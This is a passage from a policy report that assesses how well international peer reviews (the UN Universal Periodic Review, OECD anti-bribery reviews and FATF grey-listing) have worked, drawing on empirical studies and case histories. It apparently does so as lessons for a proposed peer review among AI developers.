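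A proper comparison therefore needs an estimate of what governments would have done without the review. This is hard to get because the UN reviews every state. But the Human Rights Council drew lots in September 2007 to set the order of the reviews, so the states under review in any given year differ from the rest mostly by chance. Schmidt (2025), in *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, used this lottery as a natural experiment and compared states in their review years with states that had no review that year, from 2008 to 2020. The lottery was not perfectly random, because regional quotas applied and the review year for 56 states depended on when their term on the Council ended. But Schmidt found that the two groups were very similar in population, wealth, political system and past conduct.

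In review years, governments were more likely to grant an amnesty to political opponents (4.4%, compared with 2.4% in other years) and to start prosecuting their own officials for human rights abuses (18.2%, compared with 13.5%). They were also less likely to grant those officials an amnesty. But they set up only one truth commission, an official inquiry into past abuses, in a review year, compared with 28 in other years.

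Schmidt's explanation is that governments under scrutiny take steps that look good and avoid those that might uncover new evidence against them. Reviewers often bring up prisoners and prosecutions but rarely ask for truth commissions, so a government loses little by putting one off. An AI developer that behaved the same way would switch on a visible safeguard in time for its review and postpone an internal investigation whose findings the reviewers might ask to read.

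The review had no measurable effect on torture, political killings or respect for human rights in general, and the changes in amnesties and trials did not last beyond the review year. Governments may have just rescheduled releases and prosecutions they had planned for another time. If so, there should have been fewer of them in the years just before or after the review. Schmidt found no such dip, but amnesties are so rare that a small one would be easy to miss. Schmidt also checked the results by simulating the lottery 10,000 times. The finding on opposition amnesties held up best, while the findings on trials and truth commissions were weaker when the simulations kept the review dates of the 56 Council members fixed.

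This is the best available evidence on whether the review causes anything, and it shows that the review can influence what governments do. But like Terman and Voeten's comparison between years, the method would miss any improvement that the prospect of review produces all the time. Schmidt also studied only a few kinds of official decision and did not follow individual recommendations, so we can't determine from the results what share of the 48% is due to the review.

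*Conflict-related sexual violence and the Universal Periodic Review* (Dietrich, Hug and Pauselli, 2025) tests more directly whether armed forces commit less sexual violence after other governments raise the subject in a review. It uses three measures of the violence, based on reports from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the US State Department. When Dietrich and colleagues matched states with similar histories, they found weak signs of a small fall in the Human Rights Watch measure, but mostly signs of a rise in the other two. They call the work very preliminary. They also had no good comparison group, because every offending state had received recommendations under one way of classifying them, and under another so had every state in the world except Israel in 2008. A review may also draw the attention of the organisations that write the reports, so recorded violence could rise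 while actual violence stayed the same.

Dietrich and colleagues add that there are few solid assessments of the review's effect, and nobody seems to have made the comparison that would settle the question. A researcher would have to record what each government was planning before its review, track both the reforms that reviewers recommended and similar ones that nobody recommended, and have independent judges score both. The lottery would make this easier for the first cycle, because a state reviewed in 2008 can be compared with a similar one still waiting in 2010.

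### A commission in Pakistan and a debate in Botswana

In 2008, Pakistan accepted recommendations from Egypt, Ireland and the United Kingdom to set up a national human rights institution. It passed a law creating one in June 2012. At its second review that year, eight governments raised the subject again, and Egypt recommended that Pakistan give such institutions enough resources to work effectively and independently. The commission got a chairperson and six members in 2015 and started work.

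Pakistan took seven years to set up the commission, so its score would have depended on when it was checked. Halfway through the first cycle, there was no law to create the commission. In 2012 the government could truthfully report that it had passed one, though the commission existed only on paper. Egypt's second recommendation was useful because it addressed what was still missing. It is impossible to say whether Pakistan would have set up the commission anyway, but there are other signs that it took its reviews seriously. Schmidt notes that governments repeatedly criticised Pakistan in 2008 for letting officials go unpunished, and that it opened nine trials of officials for human rights violations in 2010, up from two in 2007.

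Botswana received 33 recommendations about the death penalty over its first two reviews and accepted two, both from Uruguay in 2013. These were to tell families the date of a relative's execution in advance and to hold a public debate on the death penalty. The second committed the government to very little, since it could hold a debate without changing the law. Two years later, a coalition of Botswanan non-profits reported that the government had done nothing to arrange one. The coalition had an interest in the subject, but a public debate would have been hard to miss. Botswana still had time to hold one before its next review, and nobody at the UN was going to ask about it until then.

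### The charge of ritualism

A 2014 book of essays on the review, edited by the legal scholars Hilary Charlesworth and Emma Larking, is subtitled *Rituals and Ritualism*. A ritual can be harmless or even useful, as when a minister has to answer other governments in public. Ritualism means following an institution's procedures while losing sight of its purpose, or as a way to avoid serving that purpose. It appeals to governments because they get credit for taking human rights seriously without having to treat anyone differently. An AI developer would be doing the same if it went through peer review to get credit for taking safety seriously without changing its practices.

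There is a good deal of evidence for the charge, some of it from the review's supporters. UPR Info complained in 2014 that governments often rush to act just before they write their next report, which leads to the "checking off of boxes" and leaves the causes of problems unaddressed. UPR Info (2026) also complained that governments waste the Council meeting at which they formally commit themselves to recommendations, often by repeating what they have already put in writing.

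In an extreme case, Syria accepted recommendations to investigate abuses in its civil war and later told reviewers that it had set up a military inspection committee, which had led to 282 complaints by 2016. New Security Beat described this as a positive outcome, but it is at least as likely that the committee merely gave the government something to report. The army was inspecting itself during a war it was fighting, and the number of complaints is no evidence that anyone stopped committing abuses or went to prison for them.

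Defenders of the review reply that it brings in people who would otherwise have no say. More than 100 Thai organisations joined a coalition to take part in Thailand's second review, and according to OpenGlobalRights' *A butterfly effect*, officials who met the coalition in December 2015 were pleasantly surprised by how constructive it was. UPR Info credits the review with helping to make campaigners for gay and transgender rights legitimate participants in public life in Vietnam and Sri Lanka. UPR Info runs meetings for such groups, so it is not a neutral judge, but Schmidt has some independent evidence that the review gets people's attention. Google searches on human rights topics rise in a country when it is reviewed, and newspapers in Burma covered the country's 2011 review at length and quite candidly despite heavy censorship.

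Another reply to the charge of ritualism is that the review reaches every state, including those that have joined few human rights treaties and so escape scrutiny by most of the UN's expert committees. Lane and Storey point out that the recent refusals to take part have weakened this argument. Even perfect attendance would do little to answer the charge, since a government can attend without intending to change anything.

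The most convincing reply is that the review leaves a public record for others to use. Belgium's first review didn't mention French speakers in Flanders, but a group that defends them used its general recommendations on minorities to lobby for two European agreements that would protect its members. In Mozambique, the UN wrote the recommendations into its development plan for 2012 to 2015. A government's intentions in accepting a recommendation matter less if somebody else can hold it to the text. But this requires people who are free to do so, and wartime Syria had very few. For AI developers, the equivalent would be employees, journalists, customers and regulators, most of whom are much better placed to complain.

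The charge of ritualism is therefore about half right. Schmidt's results show that governments made themselves look better in review years while torture continued at the same rate. But they did so partly by releasing political opponents from prison and putting officials on trial, which are real changes for the people involved.

### Between one review and the next

Few governments regularly report on their progress unless they have to. Lane counted 89 states that had submitted a voluntary mid-term report for at least one of the first three cycles, but only 26 that had submitted one for all three. The reports vary widely in length and quality. A good one can revise a state's earlier position. Denmark, for example, announced with its 2014 report that it now accepted 20 of the 51 recommendations it had only noted three years earlier. But governments that report voluntarily are likely to be those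 with progress to show, so reports are probably least common from states that have made little progress, where they would be most useful.

Some governments have set up permanent bodies to track recommendations. Paraguay's system, SIMORE, is the usual model. The foreign and justice ministries run it jointly, and more than 50 officials from all three branches of government work in groups by subject. Each group identifies the policies relevant to its recommendations, chooses indicators of progress and enters the results in a shared database. Without something like this, a recommendation about prisons accepted by diplomats in Geneva may never reach the officials who run the prisons. Kenya took a similar approach in 2015, when officials and non-profits drew up a plan that gave every recommendation an indicator and a deadline tied to the country's development programme.

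OpenGlobalRights presents these bodies as one of the main things that make implementation more likely. This is plausible, but the evidence consists of 45 interviews, largely with people involved in the process, and cases that UPR Info picked as good examples. A government that sets up a tracking system probably cares more about its recommendations than one that doesn't, and nobody has compared similar countries with and without such a system. Tracking can itself become a ritual if officials fill in the database and do little else.

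Local campaigners do much of the remaining work. They supplied most of the evidence for UPR Info's study, and in Mongolia non-profits and the national human rights institution wrote separate mid-term reports, then met the foreign ministry to discuss them. Campaigners are constantly short of money. Governments can apply to a UN fund for help with implementation, but UPR Info found no equivalent for non-profits, even though they are often the only ones checking.

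The reviewing governments could do more of this themselves by returning to their earlier recommendations, as Egypt did with Pakistan. UPR Info looked for second-cycle recommendations that followed up on first-cycle ones and found few. ISHR reported that shortly before the third cycle began, the United Kingdom and 66 other states reaffirmed their commitment to making every recommendation precise and practical, but requests for a specific step were no more common in that cycle than before.

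## OECD reviews of laws against foreign bribery

The 1997 Anti-Bribery Convention requires its members to make it a crime for their companies to bribe foreign officials. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, runs a peer review to check that they do so. The United States banned such bribes on its own in 1977, which put American companies at a disadvantage against rivals that could still pay them. Every country therefore had a reason to wait for the others to act. The convention addresses this problem, which AI developers would recognise.

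The OECD's *Working Group on Bribery* lists 46 members, eight of them from outside the OECD, including Brazil and South Africa. *Ukraine joins OECD anti-bribery pact* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Ukraine completed the legal steps to join in December 2026.

### How a review works

The Working Group on Bribery, in which every member has representatives, carries out the reviews. OECD (2023), a monitoring guide, sets out the procedure. Two countries examine each member. Where possible, one of them has a similar legal system and one took part in the previous review. Each examining country sends two experts, ideally including a police officer or prosecutor experienced in corruption cases. The experts work with the OECD's permanent secretariat. For the last American follow-up, in 2022, the examiners came from Argentina and the United Kingdom, and OECD (2025) lists a lawyer from Britain's Serious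 Fraud Office among them.

The government under review answers a questionnaire. The team then visits for two to four days to question officials, judges, members of parliament, companies and campaigners, and compares their answers. The secretariat drafts a report with recommendations, the examiners revise it, and the government can offer corrections. The whole Working Group debates the draft in three readings before adopting and publishing it.

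The Working Group adopts reports by "consensus minus one", which means the country under review can have its objections recorded but can't veto the report. Any other member can still veto it, so in principle one ally is enough to soften a report. If a group of five AI developers used the same rule, the company under review would need only one ally among the other four to do this.

Each country examines two others per cycle, which gives examiners a motive for reciprocal leniency. The secretariat is the main safeguard against this. Its staff take part in every review, write the first draft and are responsible for applying the same standard to every country. If the examiners disagree with each other or with the secretariat, the draft must record the disagreement for the whole group to settle, so a lenient examiner can't remove a criticism without the group knowing.

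The reviews have become more demanding in stages. Phase 1, in the late 1990s, checked whether each country's laws met the convention's standard on paper, and Phase 2, from 2002, checked whether the country was applying them properly. Jensen and Malesky (2017), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, explain that both phases dealt mainly with legal texts. Phase 3, from 2010, was the first to examine closely whether countries punished companies that paid bribes. In Australia's review, for example, reviewers criticised the fact that 28 referrals to the federal police had led to prosecutions in only one case. Phase 4 began in 2016 and concentrates on enforcement and on weaknesses that earlier reviews found. A similar sequence for AI developers would first examine the wording of their safety frameworks, then what they did when a model crossed a threshold.

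Two years after the report, the government must report in writing on what it has done about each recommendation. The Working Group then decides whether each one counts as implemented, partly implemented or not implemented. This avoids a problem with the UN review, where implementation rates depend on who is asked. National Law Review's *Italy's Failure to Uphold Anti-Bribery Convention Exposed by OECD Report* (2025) reports that Italy had implemented 18 recommendations, partly implemented 7 and not implemented 23. Lithuania did much better, leaving only 8 of 49 unimplemented, according to *OECD Acknowledges Lithuania's Significant Progress in Implementing Foreign Bribery Recommendations* (2025) from STT, its anti-corruption agency.

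### When a country does not act

If a country keeps falling short, the OECD Working Group on Bribery can require a second, narrower review or use any of eleven listed measures, in any order. The table shows which of these measures appear in the group's *Public Summary Record* (2025) of its March 2025 meeting.

| Measure | What it involves | Countries concerned in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Expedited reporting | Extra progress reports, up to one per meeting | Germany |
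| Monitoring sub-group | A few members follow the country closely | Hungary |
| Letter from the chair | Sent to the responsible ministers | Norway, Spain, Hungary |
| Diplomatic engagement | The country's ambassador attends a meeting | Denmark |
| Action plan | The country proposes specific fixes | Hungary, Mexico, Poland |
| Technical mission | Experts visit to discuss solutions | Slovenia |
| High-level mission | The chair and senior delegates meet ministers | Peru, Slovenia |
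| Public statement | The group publicly expresses concern | None |
| Due diligence warning | The group advises that the country's companies may need closer checks | None |
| High-priority list | An online list of important recommendations not yet carried out | None |
| Suspension | The country can't advance to the next phase | None |

Most of these measures only take up a government's time and embarrass it. A due diligence warning could also cost the country's companies money, since banks and business partners might respond with slower and more expensive checks. It is still a weaker threat than the lists kept by the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews defences against money laundering. Drago Kos, then the OECD group's chair, admitted in 2015 that countries with little interest in their image "may not decide to do much in this area".

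Many countries seem to have done little to enforce their foreign bribery laws. By the end of 2024, members had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings, according to OECD's *5 key data insights on how the worlds largest economies are combatting* (2026). They had also imposed 201 administrative and civil sanctions. But 16 of the 46 members had never reported any sanction. New criminal sanctions against individuals fell from about 30 a year between 1999 and 2021 to about 22 a year between 2022 and 2024. Belgium has improved its laws since 2013 but has convicted only five individuals and no companies in that time, according to Belga News Agency's *OECD*.

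The reviews have therefore been much better at getting countries to pass laws than at getting them to enforce them. Some of the 16 countries may have few multinational companies and so few cases to bring. Sanctions are also a poor measure of bribery itself, since a country might have few because its companies are honest or because nobody is investigating.

### Bribes in Vietnam

Jensen and Malesky tried to measure the bribery directly, using a large annual survey of foreign companies in Vietnam with results published from 2010 to 2016. About 59% of the foreign investors came from countries in the convention, mainly South Korea and Japan. Most of the others came from Taiwan, China and Singapore.

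Asking companies directly whether they paid bribes would have given misleading results. When the reviews turned to enforcement in 2010, the share of companies from member countries that refused to answer a standard question about bribery rose from about 26% to 33%. A fall in admitted bribery might therefore have meant only that guilty companies had stopped answering.

The survey avoided this problem by using a list question. A random half of the companies saw a list of three innocent ways to speed up their registration, such as hiring a local law firm. The other half saw the same list plus a fourth item, paying an informal charge. Companies reported only how many items they had used, not which ones. The first half averaged 1.629 items and the second 1.882. Since the two halves were otherwise alike, the difference of 0.253 implies that about 25% of companies had paid a bribe.

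Jensen and Malesky then compared companies that had registered before 2010 with those that registered later. The bribery rate fell from 30% to about 22% among companies from member countries, and rose from 21% to almost 27% among companies from other countries. After adjusting for industry, size and similar differences, they estimate that bribery by companies from member countries fell by 19.3 percentage points relative to the others. The standard error is 7.3 points, so the true figure could plausibly be between 5 and 34 points.

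This overstates the change in conduct. In the same calculation, bribery by companies from non-member countries rose by 14.4 points, so bribery by companies from member countries fell by only about 5 points. Most of the effect comes from a rise elsewhere that companies from member countries did not share.

The size of the effect therefore depends on why companies from non-member countries began to bribe more. Jensen and Malesky assume that bribery would have risen among all foreign companies, because there was more money to be made in Vietnam after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2007. But elsewhere they suggest that Vietnamese officials may have demanded more bribes from companies from non-member countries to replace lost income. In that case the convention itself caused some of the rise, which Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) call "regulatory leakage", and 19.3 points overstates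 how much it reduced bribery by companies from member countries. The extra bribery by companies from non-member countries was large enough to cancel out the reduction, according to Duke Center for International Development's *Did OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery*. A review that covered only some AI developers could have a similar side effect if customers who disliked the resulting safeguards moved to developers outside the review.

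Jensen and Malesky also asked whether companies were responding to the risk of punishment or only of a bad reputation. Companies from countries with at least some enforcement improved by 22.5 points relative to companies from non-member countries, and those from countries with none improved by 13.9. Jensen and Malesky conclude that concern for reputation stops companies from bribing more, but that only enforcement makes them bribe less. They may be right, but the gap between the two figures is smaller than the standard error of either. The comparison among Asian investors is better evidence that reputation matters. Japanese and South Korean companies improved by 21 points relative to Taiwanese and Singaporean ones, even though Japan and South Korea punished almost nobody.

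The study also covers only one country, and its before-and-after comparison covers only bribes paid during registration. A second list question covered kickbacks on government contracts, but only for the past year, so there was no earlier rate for comparison. The main list counts hiring a law firm as innocent, although law firms and consultants sometimes pay bribes for their clients. A company that switched to paying through a consultant in 2010 would therefore appear to have stopped. Anything else that affected companies from member countries from 2010 onward, such as heavier fines, would also be counted as part of the effect. Still, this is rare evidence that a review among governments changed the conduct of the companies it was ultimately aimed at.

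### Britain and the BAE case

In December 2006, Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped its investigation into whether the arms manufacturer BAE Systems had paid bribes to win contracts in Saudi Arabia. The Saudis had threatened to stop cooperating with Britain against terrorism, and the British government said that continuing the investigation would endanger national security. Article 5 of the convention forbids members to let "the potential effect upon relations with another State" influence an investigation, but it doesn't mention national security. Britain's highest court ruled in 2008 that dropping the case was lawful, without settling what Article 5 required.

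The Working Group expressed serious concern within weeks and ordered an extra review in March 2007. Its report, published in October 2008, covered much more than the BAE case. British law still relied on statutes passed between 1889 and 1916, which made it very difficult to prosecute a company, and Britain had not convicted any company of foreign bribery in the ten years since it ratified the convention. The Working Group warned that without a new law, business partners and development banks might have to check British companies more carefully. In April 2010 Parliament passed the Bribery Act, which created a specific offence of bribing foreign officials and made companies liable for failing to prevent bribery on their behalf.

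Jensen and Malesky consider Britain's commitments under the convention a strong motive for the Act. They found the bribery rate among British companies in Vietnam fell from 45% to 24% after 2010. These figures are very rough because companies from the whole European Union made up only about 8% of the sample. The Act also didn't take effect until July 2011.

The Act had other causes. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, had recommended replacing the old statutes in 1998, and a draft bill failed in 2003 after a parliamentary committee criticised it. The Commission published a new draft only a month after the Working Group's 2008 report, so it must have started work well before the report came out. Campaigners had taken the Serious Fraud Office to court over BAE. American prosecutors had opened their own investigation, and in 2010 BAE pleaded guilty to making false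 statements and paid a $400 million fine.

But the British government had known for a decade that its law was inadequate and hadn't replaced it, although the Working Group had criticised the law since its first review. After 2006, the criticism came with a scandal and a threat to British business. The review probably made an existing plan for reform urgent, but the Serious Fraud Office never reopened the investigation.

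### The American pause in 2025

On February 10, 2025, President Trump ordered a pause in enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the 1977 law that the convention was meant to spread to other countries. The United States had been one of the few members to enforce its law actively, so the order tested what the group could do when a powerful member changed its policy.

When the Working Group met a month later, the United States gave an oral update, other members expressed concern, and the group invited the United States to report back in June. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2025* (2025) cites media reports that some members questioned whether the order breached the convention. At the same meeting, the group agreed to write to Norway's justice minister about slow reforms, rejected Poland's action plan as insufficient, and asked for Denmark's ambassador to attend the next meeting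 because Denmark's reports were late. The group treated the United States more leniently, perhaps partly because the American order was only a month old, while the other countries were behind on recommendations from completed reviews.

The United States resumed enforcement in June 2025. Its peers deserve little credit for this, because the order that paused enforcement had already set the pause at 180 days. The new guidelines require prosecutors to consider whether a case would advance national security, which the Justice Department says depends partly on American companies "gaining strategic business advantages", according to JD Supra's *DOJ resumes FCPA enforcement with new guidelines*. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for June 2025* (2025) contrasts the guidelines with Article 5 of the convention, which rules out considerations of national economic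 interest. So three months after its peers objected, the United States adopted a policy that is hard to reconcile with the convention.

Enforcement continued, and prosecutors unsealed their first new indictment in August 2025, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Autumn Review 2025* (2025). A former sales manager at the aircraft maintenance company BizJet pleaded guilty in October 2026, though prosecutors had announced the charges in 2013, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026). In *A Year Later*, Nephew (2026) argues that the pause and staff cuts have weakened American enforcement and the country's leadership against corruption.

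The group's remaining sanctions would be hard to use against the United States. A due diligence warning works only if banks and companies act on it, and few are in a position to treat all American companies as suspect. The OECD's governing council suspended Russia from most of the Working Group's activities in April 2022, but the reason was the invasion of Ukraine, not Russia's record on bribery, and Russia remained subject to monitoring.

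The other members' strongest response is to bring cases themselves. In March 2025, prosecutors from Britain, France and Switzerland formed a joint taskforce against international bribery, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for March 2025* (2025). The Bribery Act applies to foreign companies that do part of their business in Britain, so an American company that US prosecutors ignore could still be charged there. AI developers have no comparable power over one another.

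## Money laundering reviews by the Financial Action Task Force

Money laundering means disguising money from crime so that criminals can spend it openly. After the United States made it a crime in the 1980s, criminals could still move money through countries that had no such law, and American banks had to follow rules that their foreign rivals did not. In 1989 the G7 countries and several others set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which writes common standards and reviews whether countries meet them. It has about 40 members, and most other countries belong to regional bodies that have agreed to follow the same standards.

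FATF can't fine a country, but it publishes a list of those that fall short of its standards, and banks around the world read it. The UN review has no sanctions and the OECD group mostly relies on letters and visits, so FATF is better evidence of what peer review can do when failing it may cost a country money.

*FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) recounts that FATF had no blacklist in its early years, when its members couldn't even agree to publish a list of countries with good systems. They named more than 20 offenders in 2000 and 2001, removed them all by 2006 and then dropped the process, largely because the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) objected. The present listing system dates from 2010.

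### How a mutual evaluation works

FATF calls its peer review a mutual evaluation. The standard is a set of 40 Recommendations on matters such as criminal law, banks' checks on their customers and the confiscation of criminal money. Assessors from other countries review a country's written rules, then visit to see how they work in practice. Under FATF's procedures, the assessors draft a report and a list of priority actions. After the draft is checked for quality and consistency, the members debate it at a plenary meeting.

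The report rates technical compliance and effectiveness separately. Technical compliance covers a country's written rules, and each Recommendation gets one of four grades, from compliant to non-compliant. Effectiveness covers results, such as whether the authorities can find out who really owns a company. A review of AI developers could likewise give one grade for the commitments in a safety framework and another for how well the safeguards work.

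A country with too many failing grades becomes eligible for listing, but first gets time to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, the members can put it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. Its government commits to an action plan with deadlines, and FATF updates the list three times a year. Monaco joined the list in June 2024, and by mid-October 2026 FATF had found its plan substantially complete, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026). FATF removed it on October 30, along with Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) reported in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* that Vietnam stayed on the list and received a warning about slow reform.

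A separate blacklist contains only Iran, North Korea and Burma. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to require extra checks on business with Burma.

### Why banks care

Grey-listing matters, even though it doesn't forbid anyone to do business with a country, because governments already require banks to examine risky customers more closely. Governments fine banks that don't, and these fines came to nearly $2 billion in 2021. But banks have no agreed way to measure how risky a country is. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, the political scientist Julia Morse said that the list gives them a clear and credible signal that fits easily into a risk model. Regulators encourage banks to use the list. The US Treasury's financial crime office told American banks in October 2026 to consider FATF's position on the listed countries when reviewing their own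 policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

Customers in a listed country may then face slower payments and higher fees, and some foreign banks stop dealing with the country. Local banks respond by asking their government for stricter regulation, which they seldom do otherwise. In the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad campaigned for reform.

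Other governments don't have to impose sanctions themselves, so the list creates few political problems for them. But the system depends on banks that must judge risk and could be penalized for judging it badly. A list of AI developers with poor safeguards would have much less effect on customers who face no penalty for using those developers' models.

### Listing and laws against terrorist financing

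FATF began working on terrorist financing after the attacks of September 11, 2001. About 20 countries had strong laws against it by 2009, and more than 100 had them about six years later. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, attributes much of this change to the list.

The study, detailed in Morse's appendix, followed countries from 2010 to 2015 and estimated how quickly those without a strong law passed one. In the simplest version, which covered 132 countries and 72 new laws, countries on the list passed a law at almost nine times the rate of the others. With controls for factors such as democracy, terrorism risk and alliance with the United States, the rate was between about six and eight times as high. Missing data reduced the sample to 87 countries in the version with the most controls. Over five years, almost every listed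 country passed a strong law, compared with about 25% of the rest.

Countries on the list had done badly in their reviews, so the reviews alone might have prompted them to act. Morse controlled for this by including whether a country's grades were bad enough to make it eligible for listing. Eligibility by itself made almost no difference, and FATF membership had no clear effect. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that a bad review did little to speed up legislation unless a public listing followed. That is discouraging for a review among AI developers that produces only a report.

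Listing also had a larger effect in countries that were more integrated into international banking, which is what we would expect if governments act because of banks. But listing brings other kinds of pressure too. A listed government faces public embarrassment, closer monitoring and an action plan that may include passing this very law. Turkey, a FATF member, was also threatened with suspension. The study provides strong evidence that listing leads governments to pass laws, but weaker evidence that banks are the reason.

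### What grey-listing costs

If banks are the reason listing works, less money should flow into listed countries. Morse found that cross-border bank lending to them fell by about 15%. Case-Ruchala and Nance reran the analysis and found that missing data had left only 10 of the 47 listed countries in the sample. When they dropped the control variables and included all 47, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. They also found no effect on foreign investment in shares and bonds.

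Dropping the controls could introduce other errors, though it made little difference in the smaller sample. In an appendix, Morse also uses different economic controls to analyze 57 countries, listed and unlisted, and estimates that lending fell by about a quarter. Morse then repeated the analysis as if the listings of 2010 to 2012 had happened in 2006 to 2008, and found no fall in lending in those earlier years. This makes it less likely that the listed countries were already in decline, but the result still seems to depend heavily on which countries have complete data.

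In an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) studied all capital inflows to emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Many things affect capital flows, and some also make a country more likely to be grey-listed. To account for these, they used a machine learning method to select from 2,842 possible control variables, first those that best predicted capital inflows and then those that best predicted grey-listing, and put both sets into an ordinary regression. Inflows around the time of a listing were lower by 7.6% of GDP (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 10.5%).

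That would be a very large loss, since only about a quarter of emerging and developing countries suffered a bigger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis. The estimate covers the three quarters before FATF's announcement as well as the three after it, so other problems in the country may explain part of the fall, though investors may also have anticipated the listing. The estimate was 4.8% when it covered only one quarter on each side. Only 0.7% of the data came from the periods around listings.

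A more recent Inter-American Development Bank study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), estimates a smaller fall in inflows, of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. It also compares flows just before and just after FATF published a listing, when little else about the country would have changed, and finds a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. This comparison better separates the effect of the listing from the country's other problems, so the lower figures are more believable, though still large enough to worry a finance minister.

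Governments may also be reacting to a cost they expect but wouldn't actually bear. Case-Ruchala and Nance report that most FATF insiders consider the lists necessary, and suggest that people may not have updated their beliefs as conditions changed. A threat can work without being carried out, as long as governments believe it. A list of AI developers might work the same way, but probably only until a listed company noticed that its sales hadn't fallen.

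### Good laws and poor results

Because FATF rates laws and effectiveness separately, its ratings show how far this effort went beyond passing laws. In 2022 it published a report on the evaluations of 120 countries. About 52% had the laws and regulations needed to identify the real owners of companies, but only 9% met the standard for effectiveness, according to Vixio's *More Work To Be Done, FATF Compliance Report Says*. JD Supra summarised the report as finding that countries had largely treated the changes as a "check the box" exercise.

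The gap of 43 percentage points is a rough measure of ritual compliance under strong pressure. It probably overstates the problem, because sincere governments can also fail. New laws take years to produce results, and some countries have weak courts or few trained investigators. Federici argues in *Reassessing Structural, Contextual Constraints in FATF Evaluations*, based on the reports on Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, that assessors treat such constraints as mere background and so expect too much. But a gap this wide is hard to explain by delays and weak institutions alone. Governments responded most to the part of the standard that outsiders could check most easily, as they did in the OECD's bribery reviews.

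Good laws don't guarantee that banks will be careful. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and J.C. Sharman ran field experiments in which they approached banks around the world as fictitious clients, with details meant to arouse suspicion. Banks often offered to serve them anyway, and those in the leading financial powers were among the most likely to do so.

Nobody knows whether the system has reduced money laundering. GCSP's *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* cites estimates of between $1.6 trillion and $4 trillion laundered each year, a range so wide that even a large improvement could go unnoticed. Terrorist attacks are easier to count, and Morse says they become fewer and less deadly after a country adopts a comprehensive law on terrorist financing. Morse cautions that this doesn't show the law caused the decline, since a government worried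 enough to pass it is probably taking other measures against terrorism too.

Some governments may also reform just enough to leave the list. Nine of the 19 countries on the grey list in February 2021, including Pakistan, Panama and Morocco, had been on it before and left between 2013 and 2016. Between their exit and their return, FATF had begun to rate effectiveness as well as laws, so some of the nine may have failed a harder test without undoing any reforms. Even so, their earlier exits were poor evidence that their systems worked.

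### The round now under way

FATF redesigned its reviews in response to the 2022 findings, and the new round began in late 2025. FATF's *What Will Change in the Next Round of Assessments?* says the reviews will focus more on effectiveness and on each country's main risks. A country with a large property market and little terrorism, for example, should no longer get much credit for excellent rules on terrorist financing if criminals can easily buy houses. FATF also says that reports will recommend specific actions with timelines and that the cycle will last six years instead of an average of ten.

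After an evaluation, a country has three years to address its deficiencies. If it fails, it automatically faces measures that can include a public statement of concern (FATF, 2022). Making some response automatic should help, because members no longer have to decide each time whether to confront a friendly country. The new recommendations resemble the specific requests that governments refuse about half the time in the UN review, but refusing a FATF recommendation could lead to a listing.

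It is too early to know whether results will improve. Assessors need more judgement to rate effectiveness, which gives governments more to dispute. Governments could also learn to produce good numbers for the visit. Morse says FATF wants to pay more attention to how much criminal money countries freeze and recover. These amounts are better evidence than a statute, but a government could increase them by pursuing easy cases.

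### Who bears the cost

Some governments have used the standards as a pretext to freeze opponents' bank accounts on false charges and to collect sensitive banking information on non-profits, according to RUSI's *FATF standards used to target political opponents, says report* (2024). FATF didn't ask for any of this, but the international demand for stricter financial laws gives such governments a respectable reason to pass them, and the pressure to get off the list encourages them to do it quickly.

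Poor countries bear much of the financial cost. Morse describes Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks and now have only one, which can charge more. Foreign banks left Vanuatu and Nauru altogether for a time. Grey-listing is only one cause, since rules on bank capital also made small markets less attractive. But Lagarda and Verastegui find that inflows fall mainly in emerging and developing economies after grey-listing, and that only 40% to 70% of the lost flows return after a country leaves the list. FATF has told banks to assess risks case by case instead of cutting off whole countries, but it has no power over how they respond, and a small market may not earn a bank enough to pay for the extra checks.

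The reviews are also a burden. AML Intelligence (2022) points out that in countries with few specialists, the officials who write progress reports for FATF are often the same ones who are supposed to carry out the reforms.

The list also consists mostly of countries that are not FATF members. Of the 57 countries that FATF listed between February 2010 and June 2016, only Argentina, Greece and Turkey were members. *Do Things Fall Apart?* (Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro, 2024) challenges the assumption that the process of evaluating and sanctioning countries is infallible. Members do have better systems on average. About 43% of them achieved high or substantial effectiveness in the last round, compared with 14% of the countries in regional bodies. But Germany and Brazil, which were never on the list in those years, were slower than some listed countries to pass comprehensive laws on terrorist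 financing. The United States still attracts hidden money because of gaps in its rules on trusts and property.

FATF has used listing, its strongest tool, mainly against countries with little say in its decisions. In a review among the five leading AI developers, every company listed would also have a vote on the others.

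## Nuclear plant operators reviewing one another in the United States

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that inspects and grades their plants. Every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the US has belonged to it ever since. INPO is a closer parallel to a review among AI developers than the three reviews among states are, because companies do much of the reviewing and have to pay for the resulting changes.

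### A shared risk

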